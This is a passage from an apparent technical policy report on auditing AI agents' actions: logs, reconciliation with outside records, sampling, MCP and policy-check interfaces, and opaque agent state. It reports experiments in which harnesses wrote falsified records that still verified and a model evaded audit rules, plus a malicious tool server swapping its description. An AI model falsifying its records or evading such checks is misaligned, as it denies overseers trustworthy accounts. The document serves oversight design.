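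Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, presents such a tree for a log whose keeper is not trusted. The keeper must be able to prove that an event is still in the log and that the current log agrees with earlier versions. In the paper's benchmarks, the design handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. But someone has to request the proofs, and if a provider gave one root to the employer and another to a regulator, the two would find out only by comparing roots.

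Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on the same idea. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *RFC 9162* that browsers and other software are eventually meant to refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, so that issuers have to log every certificate. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of that document, adds that anyone holding a signed timestamp from a log can later demand an inclusion proof, and it is evidence of a fault if the log's operator cannot produce one.

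An applicant database could follow the same principle and accept a rejection only if it comes with a receipt from the log. The rejection of application 287 then could not take effect without a log entry. The harness could still leave out the setting change in event 2 or misreport the files in event 5, because neither passes through that check.

### Entries that the harness never wrote

None of these techniques reveals an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the harness omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

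Omissions can also be unintentional. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of its record for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

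Careful reading is a weak safeguard against tampering. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and showed the altered and original copies separately to human annotators, three per copy. By majority vote, the annotators flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals as altered. Of three AI models, the one that best told the copies apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The researchers had screened out changes that were easy to spot, so cruder tampering might be more obvious.

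An observer outside the harness can expose omissions by numbering each event. The observer has to be outside because a harness that numbers its own events can skip one without leaving a gap in the sequence. If the observer's numbers skip from 41 to 43, event 42 is missing. The method works only for events the observer detects. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes observers at five points, including model calls, tool calls and writes to memory.

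### Comparing the log with an outside record

*Reconciliation* compares the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor the people running it write, such as a mail server's delivery record. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail server lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The mismatch shows the investigator where to look, but finding the cause takes further evidence, such as which program connected to the server.

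The comparison has to run in both directions, because looking for a log entry for each delivery on the mail server finds omissions, and looking for a delivery for each log entry finds invented or altered entries.

In the recruitment case, the employer's applicant database can confirm the rejection and its mail server can confirm the refusal email. To explain the missing licence, the investigator would need the file store's own access record. If that record showed that the store had sent two files while event 5 listed one, either the second file was lost on the way or the log was wrong. If it showed that the store had sent only one, the file tool probably requested only one.

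Dai and colleagues measured how well reconciliation works for coding agents. Their software recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes started, and the files changed on the computer. It kept this record where the harness could not edit it. Reconciliation found all 28 false records that the hash chain had accepted. In a harder test, the researchers set the comparison rules before running a new model in three harnesses. Reconciliation then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

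The rules must be written carefully, though. On an earlier set covering five record formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. But it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it allowed only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sent a final tool result back to the model, which is normal. A model that knew the rules evaded them in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record, but a one-line change to the rules stopped this.

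All the tasks involved programming and lasted at most seven minutes. The researchers checked that their own outside record was genuine by comparing it with the model supplier's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. This is good evidence when the model supplier and the harness operator are different companies, but a hosted agent's platform provider may be both. That is true in the recruitment case, so the provider's two copies would not be independent. Records from the employer's database, file store and mail server are better evidence, as long as the provider cannot alter them.

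### When "every external action is logged" can be checked

A recruitment company might tell the employer that its product logs every external action. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a statement until four things are settled, and that the parties should settle them before anyone reads the records. For the screening agent, they might agree the following:

1. The rule: every change the agent makes to an application's status needs a log entry with the application number and the new status.
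2. The actions and period: all status changes by the agent during run 5521.
3. The records and their writers: the agent's log, written by the platform provider's harness, and the change history, written by the employer's database. The investigator must be able to obtain both.
4. The decision rule: the claim is false if the database shows a change by the agent that the log lacks. It is supported if the database history is complete and every change has a matching entry. Otherwise the answer is "undecidable", and the investigator names the missing record.

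For this claim, each log entry must also include the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email, and an identifier that links it to the outside record. The investigator must check that every log entry has a matching outside record and that every outside record has a matching log entry. Most importantly, the agent must be unable to take any relevant action without going through the system that keeps the outside record. If it could also send refusals through a second mail service, a perfect match with the first service's records would not show whether those messages were logged.

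Zhao proves that an outside record of this kind is necessary, assuming that the record is accurate and that the audited company cannot alter it. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent rejects three applicants and logs all three. In the other, it rejects four and logs the same three. The logs, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases. Any method that relies on them alone must give the same answer for both histories, so it cannot safely conclude that the log is complete. This argument is enough to answer a seller who offers a "tamper-proof" log as evidence that nothing is missing.

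It is easier to prove a log incomplete than complete, since one unlogged action is enough, but the investigator must establish that the agent took that action. The screening agent should therefore have its own database account. Otherwise, a rejection that a recruiter entered by hand could look like an action missing from the agent's log.

Approvals raise a similar difficulty. If the agent's own interface records that a recruiter clicked "confirm", the only evidence of the approval comes from the system under investigation. Zhao would look for an approval that names the exact action and is recorded in a separate authorisation server. That record would still not show whether the recruiter understood what they were approving.

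System design must ensure that every action passes through one point. In *Proof of Execution*, a paper from the software company AlphaBitCore, Rhodes and Kang (2026) treat completeness as an assumption about deployment that cryptography cannot guarantee. They support this assumption by giving a single component the only credentials that can change anything. If only a logging gateway held the password to the applicant database, the agent could not reject anyone without going through the gateway. If an administrator gave the agent a second password, it could bypass the gateway. Zhao has not tested the claim-checking method on a real agent, and even a well-designed check cannot rule out an unrecorded route.

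### How many records to sample

A program can compare 400 database changes with 400 log entries in moments. Sampling is useful when each comparison takes human effort, for example when several companies hold the outside records in different formats.

Suppose a fraction f of the actions in the outside record are missing from the log. The chance that one randomly chosen action does have an entry is 1 − f, and the chance that n chosen actions all do is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one omission is therefore:

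1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of actions are missing and the investigator samples 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The formula assumes that the investigator draws actions independently, that each action has the same chance of selection, and that the investigator recognises any omission in the sample. The sample also has to come from the outside record. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for instance, an auditor might sample shipping documents. The investigator should also fix the log with a checkpoint before revealing the sample, because otherwise the log's keeper could add any selected entries that were missing.

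Treating draws as independent is a good approximation when the sample is small compared with the whole, but a poor one when drawing 300 of 400 applications. If four of the 400 entries were missing, drawing 300 without repeats would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one of them. If only the entry for application 287 were missing, the chance would be 75%, and the investigator would do better to check all 400.

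A log can be missing entries even if a sample of 300 actions finds no omissions. If 1% of a million actions were missing from the log, the sample would still miss all 10,000 of them about one time in twenty. Sampling suits a regulator who wants to know whether a company's logging is generally reliable, but not the applicant, who needs a particular entry.

### The cost of better records

Users would hardly notice the delay from recording an agent's every action before it happens, though companies may object to it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measured the delay with their own software, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. A model often takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

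Aegis also produces signed, hash-chained records. The delay that Nian and colleagues describe includes sending the call to Aegis and checking it against policy, but they do not list saving the record as part of it. The result still weakens the case for designs such as Microsoft's draft, which discards events to avoid delaying the agent. Storage may be a greater burden than delay. In the coding experiments, the outside record took up slightly more space than the logs it checked, and 2.78 times as much space as those logs in the format Dai and colleagues used.

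*Auditable Agents* also reports 617 security findings from an automated scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects. The group's own scanning tool rated 269 of them critical, and the sample included no commercial products. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept unchecked input from a model. Nian and colleagues treat the findings as a sign that these projects are not ready for audits, because an insecure tool can produce untrustworthy records. The link is indirect, because a project could log every action or none, however many such flaws it has. Dai and colleagues examined record-keeping in 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to judge the source code, and a check with a second company's model gave the same result.

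When logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to recover some information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's text as the model generates it. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, while other methods reached at most about 4%.

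This could help divide responsibility among several agents, but someone has to set it up before the work begins. It would not help the rejected applicant, whose case involves one agent and a missing file. The method cannot recover a tool result or show whether anyone approved an action. Nian and colleagues have not yet combined the scan, the interception and the recovery in one complete audit.

### Audit trails in US securities law

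Regulators can require an audit trail without prescribing how companies build it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 governs the records that broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must preserve. It used to require firms to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. According to SEC staff, amendments that took effect on 3 January 2023, with compliance due by 3 May, also let firms use an ordinary system if it can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

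*SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, sets out the requirements for the audit trail, which must be complete and time-stamped and include every modification and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. Firms must be able to export a record and its trail in both a human-readable format and a reasonably usable electronic one. If another company stores the records, it must give the regulator a written undertaking about access, and the broker-dealer remains responsible for them. A similar rule for hiring would prevent an employer from blaming a missing log on its platform provider.

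Rule 17a-4 mainly protects records that a firm has already made. It requires automatic checks that the storage process is complete and accurate, but those checks would not reveal a trade that nobody entered. A companion rule, 17a-3, specifies which records firms must create. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers only the final versions of those records. The trail covers a firm's daily record of purchases and sales, for example, but not each update during the day.

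If a regulator copied that limit for agents, an employer could keep a perfect history of the entry "application 287: rejected" but discard the tool result that explains it. A rule for agents would have to name the intermediate events companies must record and require an outside record of the actions that affect people most.

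## Open specifications for the interfaces agents use

The employer's file store may hold the best evidence about application 287, but an investigator can match its records to the agent's log only if both describe the request in compatible terms. Those terms come from an *interface specification*, a published description of the messages two systems exchange and what those messages mean. It allows someone who built neither system to record and understand the traffic between them.

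### Where an outsider could look

Five interfaces matter for oversight.

| Interface | What crosses it for application 287 | What a regulator could require |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | The context, then the model's tool calls and decision | A copy of the exact context and the version of the model that answered |
| Harness and tool | The request for the attachments, the file returned, the rejection | An identifier that both sides record, and a count of the items held and returned |
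| Agent and agent | A subtask, such as checking licences, and the answer | The identity of each agent and the authority it received |
| Harness and policy checker | The proposed rejection and the verdict on it | The rule's version, the facts the checker received and what the harness did next |
| Harness and auditor | A request for the records of run 5521 | A documented export within a fixed time |

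The interface between harness and tool is probably the best one to specify first. The tool often belongs to a different organisation from the one running the agent, as the employer's file store does in the recruitment case, so both organisations can keep a record of the same message. The interface between model and harness would reveal more, because the whole context passes through it. But the platform provider in that case runs both sides, so publishing the message format would not give the employer or a regulator a way to observe the messages.

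In 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that pass work to other agents. There is no comparable common specification for the interface auditors use, so investigators generally have to accept whatever export a product offers.

### One exchange in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used specification for connecting a harness to tools. The harness is the *client*, and a *server* offers it tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the latest release is dated 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries.

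Suppose the employer puts an MCP server in front of its file store and applicant database. The exchange for application 287 could then go like this:

1. **Authorisation.** The harness sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points to an *authorisation server*, which issues permissions. Someone at the employer signs in through a browser and approves access to read files. The harness receives an *access token*, a credential that it attaches to every later request.
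2. **Discovery.** The harness asks which protocol versions and features the server supports. Every server must be able to answer, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), but a harness may skip the question.
3. **Tool list.** The server returns the name and description of each tool and the inputs it expects. It can leave out tools that the token does not cover.
4. **Call.** The harness requests the attachments.
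5. **Result.** The server returns one file.

In simplified form, the call and the result would look like this:

```
{"id": 4, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_attachments",
   "arguments": {"application": 287},
   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-5f1c0a7be2944d3c8a6e91b2d7403f58-3b9d2c71e0a4f685-01"}}}

{"id": 4,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "structuredContent": {"files": ["CV.pdf"]},
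   "isError": false}}
```

The result follows the protocol but doesn't show the fault, because "complete" means only that the server finished handling the request, even if it returned one attachment out of two. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A server can publish a schema for its results and must then return structured data that fits it. If the schema required the number of attachments on file as well as their names, a reply with one name and a count of two would show that an attachment was missing. Whoever builds the tool decides whether to require that count.

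The number 4 is a weak identifier for an investigator because a harness can reuse a request number once the first request has been answered. A server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a recruiter's confirmation. The harness then repeats the call with the answer attached and must give it a new number, so a log that relied on request numbers would not link the original request to the call that carried the approval.

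Permissions are easier to inspect. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server. If the screening agent has a token only for reading files and tries to change an application's status, the server can refuse and name the extra permission the agent needs. The employer could therefore require a separate permission for rejecting applicants. However, a product can follow MCP without implementing authorisation at all.

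The July release also helps outside observers. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' account of the release, requests sent over the web must now carry the operation type and tool name in their headers, the part of a message that network equipment reads first. A gateway between the two companies could count every call to the rejection tool without opening any applicant's files. A tool's developer can also copy chosen inputs, such as an application number, into the headers. Every intermediary can read the headers, so the number should not reveal who the applicant is.

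### Does MCP lack tracing and logging?

On 30 September 2026 the privacy association IAPP published *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a criticism of MCP by the software engineer Duraphe. According to its summary, MCP has better access controls but "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards". The MCP specification shows that the criticism is overstated for tracing and largely correct for logging.

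The "traceparent" field in the example holds a trace identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves three fields for such data and fixes their format. A trace that starts in the recruitment company's product could therefore continue through the harness, the employer's MCP server and the file store. Some software libraries followed this convention before the July release documented it. But the fields are optional, so a harness can leave them empty and still comply.

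The July release of MCP deprecates the feature that servers used to send log messages to clients. The maintainers argue in their proposal that general tools such as OpenTelemetry are mature and do the job better. This is a reasonable engineering decision, and the old feature carried diagnostic messages rather than a record of who approved what. The MCP page on tools recommends that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes", but it does not specify any fields, format or retention period.

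The US National Security Agency had made a similar complaint before the release. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that many products built on the protocol keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, though it gives no count. The agency also describes a demonstration against WhatsApp in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. A log of tool calls alone would not show the switch, so the harness would also have to record the tool descriptions in force at each call.

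In July, a design change to the Model Context Protocol made each request carry its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, so investigators can more easily interpret a single captured message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the same change removed the session identifier, which had grouped related calls. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that companies will be tempted to treat the change as a matter of transport alone. A company whose audit records relied on session identifiers needs a replacement, and the optional trace identifier is the obvious candidate.

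The names in MCP messages are weak evidence of identity, because a client can describe itself as "ScreeningAgent 4.2" without anyone verifying it. The specification warns developers not to rely on these names for security. An investigator would get better evidence from the access token, provided the authorisation server recorded the token's recipient.

The maintainers seem unlikely to close the logging gap soon. Dumbris (2026), in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps*, reported that an earlier roadmap listed audit trails as a gap and left them to optional extensions. The newer roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on 16 November, does not include audit logging in the work planned for the next release, due on 30 March 2027. A regulator who wants an audit record from MCP products will have to ask for it separately.

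### A common interface for policy checks

MCP carries the request to reject an applicant but does not determine whether the agent is allowed to make it. Companies usually write that check into their own code, where an outsider would struggle to find it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) describes a common interface between the harness and the policy checker. It is a new part of the governance toolkit whose audit draft appeared earlier.

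Microsoft defines eight points at which the harness pauses for a check: at the start and end of a run, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and tool call. For the rejection of application 287, the check would have four steps:

1. The harness stops before the database write and passes ACS a *snapshot*, which can include the proposed action, earlier tool calls and any approvals.
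2. ACS arranges these facts in a standard form and adds evidence from other software, such as a program that detects sensitive data.
3. A policy engine applies the employer's rule, for example that no rejection may proceed without a recruiter's approval.
4. ACS returns one of four verdicts (allow, warn, deny or escalate), and the harness carries it out.

A second rule could run after the file tool replied and compare the number of files received with the number on record. The rules are stored in files outside the agent's code, so an auditor could read them without studying the whole product, and the employer could keep them if it switched to a different harness.

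The weakness is that the harness both supplies the facts for the policy check and enforces the verdict. If it reported an approval that nobody gave, it would be allowed to proceed. An auditor therefore needs the verdict, the snapshot, and an outside record to check the snapshot against. ACS is at least stricter about failures than Microsoft's audit draft, because it is meant to block the action if the policy check breaks down.

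ACS is an early specification. Microsoft's published example uses version 0.3.1-beta, and the next version of the toolkit is due to adopt ACS as its policy language. Microsoft tests whether its own software kits return the same verdict for the same snapshot. Its Python and Node kits share one core, so their agreement is weak evidence that a competitor's separate implementation, written from the specification, would return the same verdicts.

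### Whose authority an agent carries

When the agent rejects application 287, the employer's database should record both the agent and the person it was working for. If the agent uses recruiter R-14's login, the database will show only R-14, as though the recruiter had made the decision.

In 2020, the IETF published a method for identifying R-14 and the agent separately. In *token exchange* (RFC 8693), a system trades R-14's token for a new one that names R-14 as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the screening agent hands the licence check to a second agent, another exchange can add that agent to the chain of actors and give it narrower permissions. Companies can also use token exchange to issue a token that names only R-14, so a regulator would have to require the version that names both.

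According to its November roadmap, MCP's authorisation assumes a person at a browser, but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent. MCP does not yet have a standard way to authorise such agents. The maintainers plan to build on token exchange and are forming a working group to coordinate with the IETF.

WIMSE, an IETF group on the identity of software workloads, has adopted a draft on agents that Zhao calls AIMS. Adoption gives it more standing than Sharif's individual draft on logs, but as of September 2026 it was still in its first version and imposed no legal duty. Under AIMS, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation only if it leads to a grant from the authorisation server. The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the action requested but not the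 details that determine its effect. A compliant record could show that the agent asked to change an application's status but omit both the number 287 and the word "rejected".

Work at NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. Concept papers propose a project and invite comments. A separate NIST draft on documentation, which Zhao also examined, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A regulator could refer to token exchange today, but would have to write its own rule about which actions need a grant from a named person.

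### Five tests of openness

Companies call a specification "open" for different reasons, and one that is open in some respects can be closed in others. A regulator could ask five questions:

- **Text:** can anyone read the whole specification without paying or signing a confidentiality agreement?
- **Licence:** may anyone implement it, including a competitor, and does the permission cover patents?
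- **Control:** who can change it, and can outsiders see and contest a proposed change?
- **Conformance:** can a third party test whether a product follows it?
- **Access:** can an outsider connect to real products on the same terms as the provider's favoured partners?

The most prominent agent protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on 9 December 2025 with Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as co-founders. It began with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed the open-source agent goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for files that give instructions to coding agents. An unofficial copy of the foundation's code page also lists Agent2Agent among its projects.

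All three founding projects publish their text under open-source licences that let anyone use and adapt it. But a licence from the contributors cannot cover patents that other companies hold.

Control is only partly open to outsiders. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership costs $350,000, guarantees a seat on the governing board and is not currently available to others, according to the foundation's membership page. Each Platinum member also has one representative on the foundation's Technical Committee. Changes to MCP itself go through public proposals that the protocol's core maintainers review, so outsiders can at least see and comment on them. But the maintainers give priority to proposals that fit their roadmap and warn that others will face a longer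 wait and a higher bar. Audit logging is not among those priorities, so a proposal for it might have to wait.

MCP does better on conformance. Since July, a proposal on the standards track cannot become final until the test suite contains a matching scenario. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby library passed every test. These tests show that a library exchanges messages correctly, but a recruitment product could use that library and still keep no record of its tool calls. Conformance testing suits the other two projects poorly. AGENTS.md is mostly free text, so there is little to check automatically, and goose is a program rather than a protocol, so an investigator would examine its code.

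Access is the weakest point in practice. Anyone can write an MCP server, but nothing in MCP obliges a platform provider to accept one, to let a customer place a recorder in between or to answer an auditor's requests. The download figures show that developers use MCP widely, but they don't show whether providers treat everyone alike. Liu suggests that public buyers should make being able to understand and replace a harness a condition of purchase. A large employer could do the same, but a rejected applicant has no contract in which to set conditions.

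### What two earlier mandates had to specify

Regulators have twice turned an interface into an obligation in ways that bear on agents.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and California's emissions rules led to a standard diagnostic port in new cars in the United States from the 1996 model year. The connector and fault codes are common across cars, so any garage with a generic reader can find out why the engine warning light is on. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks in 2017 to build common interfaces for current accounts, so that customers could let another company read their transactions or start a payment.

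| | Car diagnostic port | UK open banking | A possible rule for hiring agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Faults that affect emissions | Current accounts at nine banks | Every tool result, permission check and status change behind a decision about an applicant |
| Performance | A warning before emissions pass a set limit, often 1.5 times the standard | Availability and speed to match the bank's own online service | Records within a fixed number of days |
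| Testing | Manufacturers check production cars with a standard reader | Shared test tools for the banks' interfaces | An outsider reads an export without using the product |
| Security | Mostly physical access to the car | Authorised companies, digital certificates and customer consent | Read-only credentials limited to one case |
| Cost | Repair information at a fair and reasonable price | The nine banks funded the implementing body; basic access is free | The provider pays for the standard export |

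The car rule covered only emissions, so manufacturers could keep the codes for other parts of the car private. Independent garages spent years seeking those codes, and Massachusetts passed a right-to-repair law in 2012. A rule for agents that covered only tool calls could similarly leave out compaction, and an investigator could not then tell whether the screening instructions had reached the model.

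Open banking shows that a working interface can still be hard to use. Several banks needed more time after the first deadline in January 2018. Customers who tried to connect another service then met slow and confusing login screens at some banks, so the implementing body issued detailed guidelines on customer experience. Similarly, if a rule only requires platform providers to export logs, a provider could comply with a form that takes months to process. The rule also needs to set response times and have someone measure them.

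The port's security flaws are a warning. It gives access to the car's internal network, and its designers assumed that anyone using it would be in the car. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego showed that a device plugged into the port could interfere with the brakes. In 2015, a San Diego team did this remotely by texting an insurance company's device plugged into the port.

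Car regulators relied heavily on an existing engineering society for the technical standards, while the British order created a new body with a trustee in charge. That body delivered a common standard, but in 2021 an independent investigation found serious failings in its governance, and the trustee resigned. An agent regulator could probably avoid the risk of similar failings by adopting parts of MCP and the IETF's work, but it would then depend on groups it does not control.

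### Would a fixed interface slow design or help attackers?

The history of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports the worry about slowing design. According to the protocol's policy on retiring features, one way of grouping messages was added in March 2025 and removed in the next release, that June. If a regulator had required companies in early 2026 to log MCP's session identifier, they would still have had to record it after the July release removed it. Car engines and bank accounts change more slowly, so the precedents offer limited reassurance on this point.

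The objection is strong against writing message formats into law but much weaker against requirements that describe a function. For example, a regulator could require the harness and the database to record a shared identifier, the new status and the grant that allowed the change every time an applicant's status changes. Companies could have met that rule with one set of fields before July and another afterward.

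Under function-based rules, two companies can satisfy the same wording with incompatible systems. A separate list of accepted specifications would reduce this problem. The law would state the function, and the regulator would list dated versions of specifications that satisfy it, updating the list without new legislation. California's car rules developed similarly, first allowing several methods of signalling through the diagnostic port and then requiring a single one from the 2008 model year.

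MCP now keeps a deprecated feature for at least twelve months, which gives a regulator time to revise such a list. Investigators may need to read older records, so old versions of the specification would have to stay available after products stop using them. A company could still use a better design of its own if an outsider could get the same facts from its export.

Security is the more serious objection for an interface that can read every applicant's file. The NSA gives examples of attackers exploiting MCP products, including a flaw in a popular testing tool that let them run their own code. When many products share a library, one flaw can expose all of them, though one repair can also fix them all if each company installs it.

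Most of NSA's examples involve agents with broad powers to act, or tools that accept input without checking it. An audit interface needs neither. It could run separately from the agent's tools, accept only read requests, and issue credentials that expire and cover a single run. The provider could log each use, so that the employer would know who had opened the records of run 5521. The car port did not separate reading from control, so the connection that reported faults could also reach the brakes.

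The case for a mandate is therefore stronger at some interfaces than at others. A shared identifier between harness and tool adds little work, because two organisations already have to agree on messages there, and it lets each check the other. A read-only design keeps the added risk of the auditor's export fairly small. A required format between model and harness would be harder to defend, because developers change that interface quickly and one company often runs both sides. A regulator would do better to require a copy of the context the model received for application 287 and let the provider choose the format, as long as the provider documents it.

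## Exporting and reading an agent's state

Some platform providers encrypt part of an agent's context, so an investigator who obtains a copy of the context for application 287 may be unable to read all of it. Customers can send this encrypted part, called *opaque state*, back to the provider but cannot read it, and it can influence every later decision in a run.

### Export, reading and reuse

A product may let customers export an agent's state in a form they cannot read, or show them its stored memories on screen with no way to download them. Even state that customers can both read and export may not be usable by another provider's model. The table shows what is usual for each kind of state, though products differ.

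| Kind of state | Can the customer export it? | Can a person read it? | Can another provider's model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | Usually, if the service keeps it | Yes, apart from encrypted parts | The readable text, after conversion |
| Compacted history | Usually | Only if the provider returns text | Only if it is text |
| Long-term memory | Depends on the product | Usually, if it is text | The text, but not the method of retrieving it |
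| Workspace files | Usually | Yes, in ordinary formats | Yes |
| Permissions | The rules; passwords and access tokens should stay behind | Yes | Only after someone rewrites them for the new harness |
| Pending tasks | If the harness keeps a list | Yes | Only after someone sets them up again |
| Model reasoning | An encrypted copy, a summary or both | Only the summary | Only the summary, as ordinary text |

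Pending tasks are easy to overlook. If the employer discovered the lost-attachment fault while 40 refusals were waiting to go out, an export without the task list would not show which emails to stop.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM, divides an agent's long-term memory into records of past tasks, stable facts, and knowledge of how to do things. Agent memory has no shared query language like SQL, which made databases interchangeable, so each harness writes and recalls memories in its own way.

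An exported memory file also doesn't show which memories the agent used. Jayaram and colleagues describe a short preference that stops appearing in search results because long tool records from one week outnumber it. A recruiter might have saved the note "licences are sometimes in a second attachment", but the harness might never have retrieved it for application 287. The log therefore has to record what the harness retrieved on each turn. It should also record who wrote each memory, because agents, users and organisations may all add to the same store.

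Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* says that developers cannot easily query, edit or export individual facts in a provider's memory service. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this criticism, since the article promotes its competing product, Otari. The IBM report describes these services more favorably, saying they offer administrative and user controls, although IBM is also developing its own memory layer. An employer could check a particular product by asking for a sample export.

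### How compaction can hide a reason

Suppose the screening agent runs on a service that compacts history as OpenAI's does. OpenAI describes the process in its developer guide:

1. The customer sets a limit on the number of tokens in the context.
2. When the context passes that limit, the service compacts the history while it is handling the request.
3. The service returns an encrypted *compaction item* and removes older material from the context.
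4. The model continues from the shortened context, and the customer sends the item back with later requests.

The guide describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes a more detailed passage from OpenAI's documentation about compaction on request. According to that passage, the service keeps every user message word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. The current guide says only that the new context can include some earlier items. Automatic compaction also puts any tools that a developer added during the run inside the encrypted item, so the item can contain part of the agent's configuration.

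Anthropic's service returns a summary that people can read. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents the January 2026 test version, in which the model writes the summary once the input passes 150,000 tokens, or another threshold the customer chooses, and later requests start from that summary. The standard prompt asks for whatever would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps. The reason for a finished rejection may not help the model continue, so a readable summary can omit it as well. Customers can replace the prompt with their own.

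A system can also remove material from the model's input without summarizing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results before a request reaches the model. The customer's transcript could then still contain an attachment that the model no longer receives.

In the earlier log for run 5521, the harness kept a readable copy of the summary at event 3. Suppose instead that it kept only an encrypted item, and a second applicant complains. The agent rejected application 112 before the compaction, and the employer's database gives the reason as "licence not accepted". The applicant holds a licence from a neighbouring region, which the employer's instructions do not mention. The agent must have decided how to treat such licences, but the turn where it decided is now inside the encrypted item. The recruitment company deleted the original messages to keep its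 requests small, as OpenAI's guide permits.

An auditor can still establish a good deal:

- The employer's database shows when the agent rejected application 112 and the short reason it gave.
- The file store's access record shows which attachments it sent.
- Any instructions that the service kept word for word show what the employer asked for.
- The log shows when compaction happened and which model was in use. A hash of the encrypted item, held by someone else, shows whether anyone has replaced it since.
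- A recorded copy of the request for application 287 shows whether the harness sent the item to the model again.

The auditor cannot find out why the agent refused the neighbouring region's licence, or whether it applied the same interpretation to applications 251 to 400.

The auditor could get indirect evidence on the second point by sending the encrypted item back with an invented application containing a similar licence, then sending the same application without the item, and repeating both many times. If the model rejected the application mainly when it had the item, something in the item probably caused the rejections. Asking the model to explain the rejection of application 112 would be weaker evidence, because the model would be writing a new explanation that nobody could check against the original.

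The provider may be able to decrypt the item, but whether an auditor can make it do so depends on the auditor's legal rights of access. The decrypted contents might still be unreadable, because OpenAI does not promise that they are ordinary text. Keeping the original history is a surer safeguard. Compaction removes the history only from the model's context, and the reason for rejecting application 112 became unavailable because the recruitment company deleted its own copy.

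### What customers see of a model's reasoning

Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers this raw text. According to Mozilla.ai, their customers get the visible output, an optional summary of the reasoning, and encrypted data that lets the model continue.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
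| Readable text | A summary, if the customer asks for one | A summary, which current models omit by default | An optional summary |
| Continuation data | Encrypted reasoning items, or a reference to data on OpenAI's servers | An encrypted copy in a field called "signature" | Encrypted "thought signatures" |
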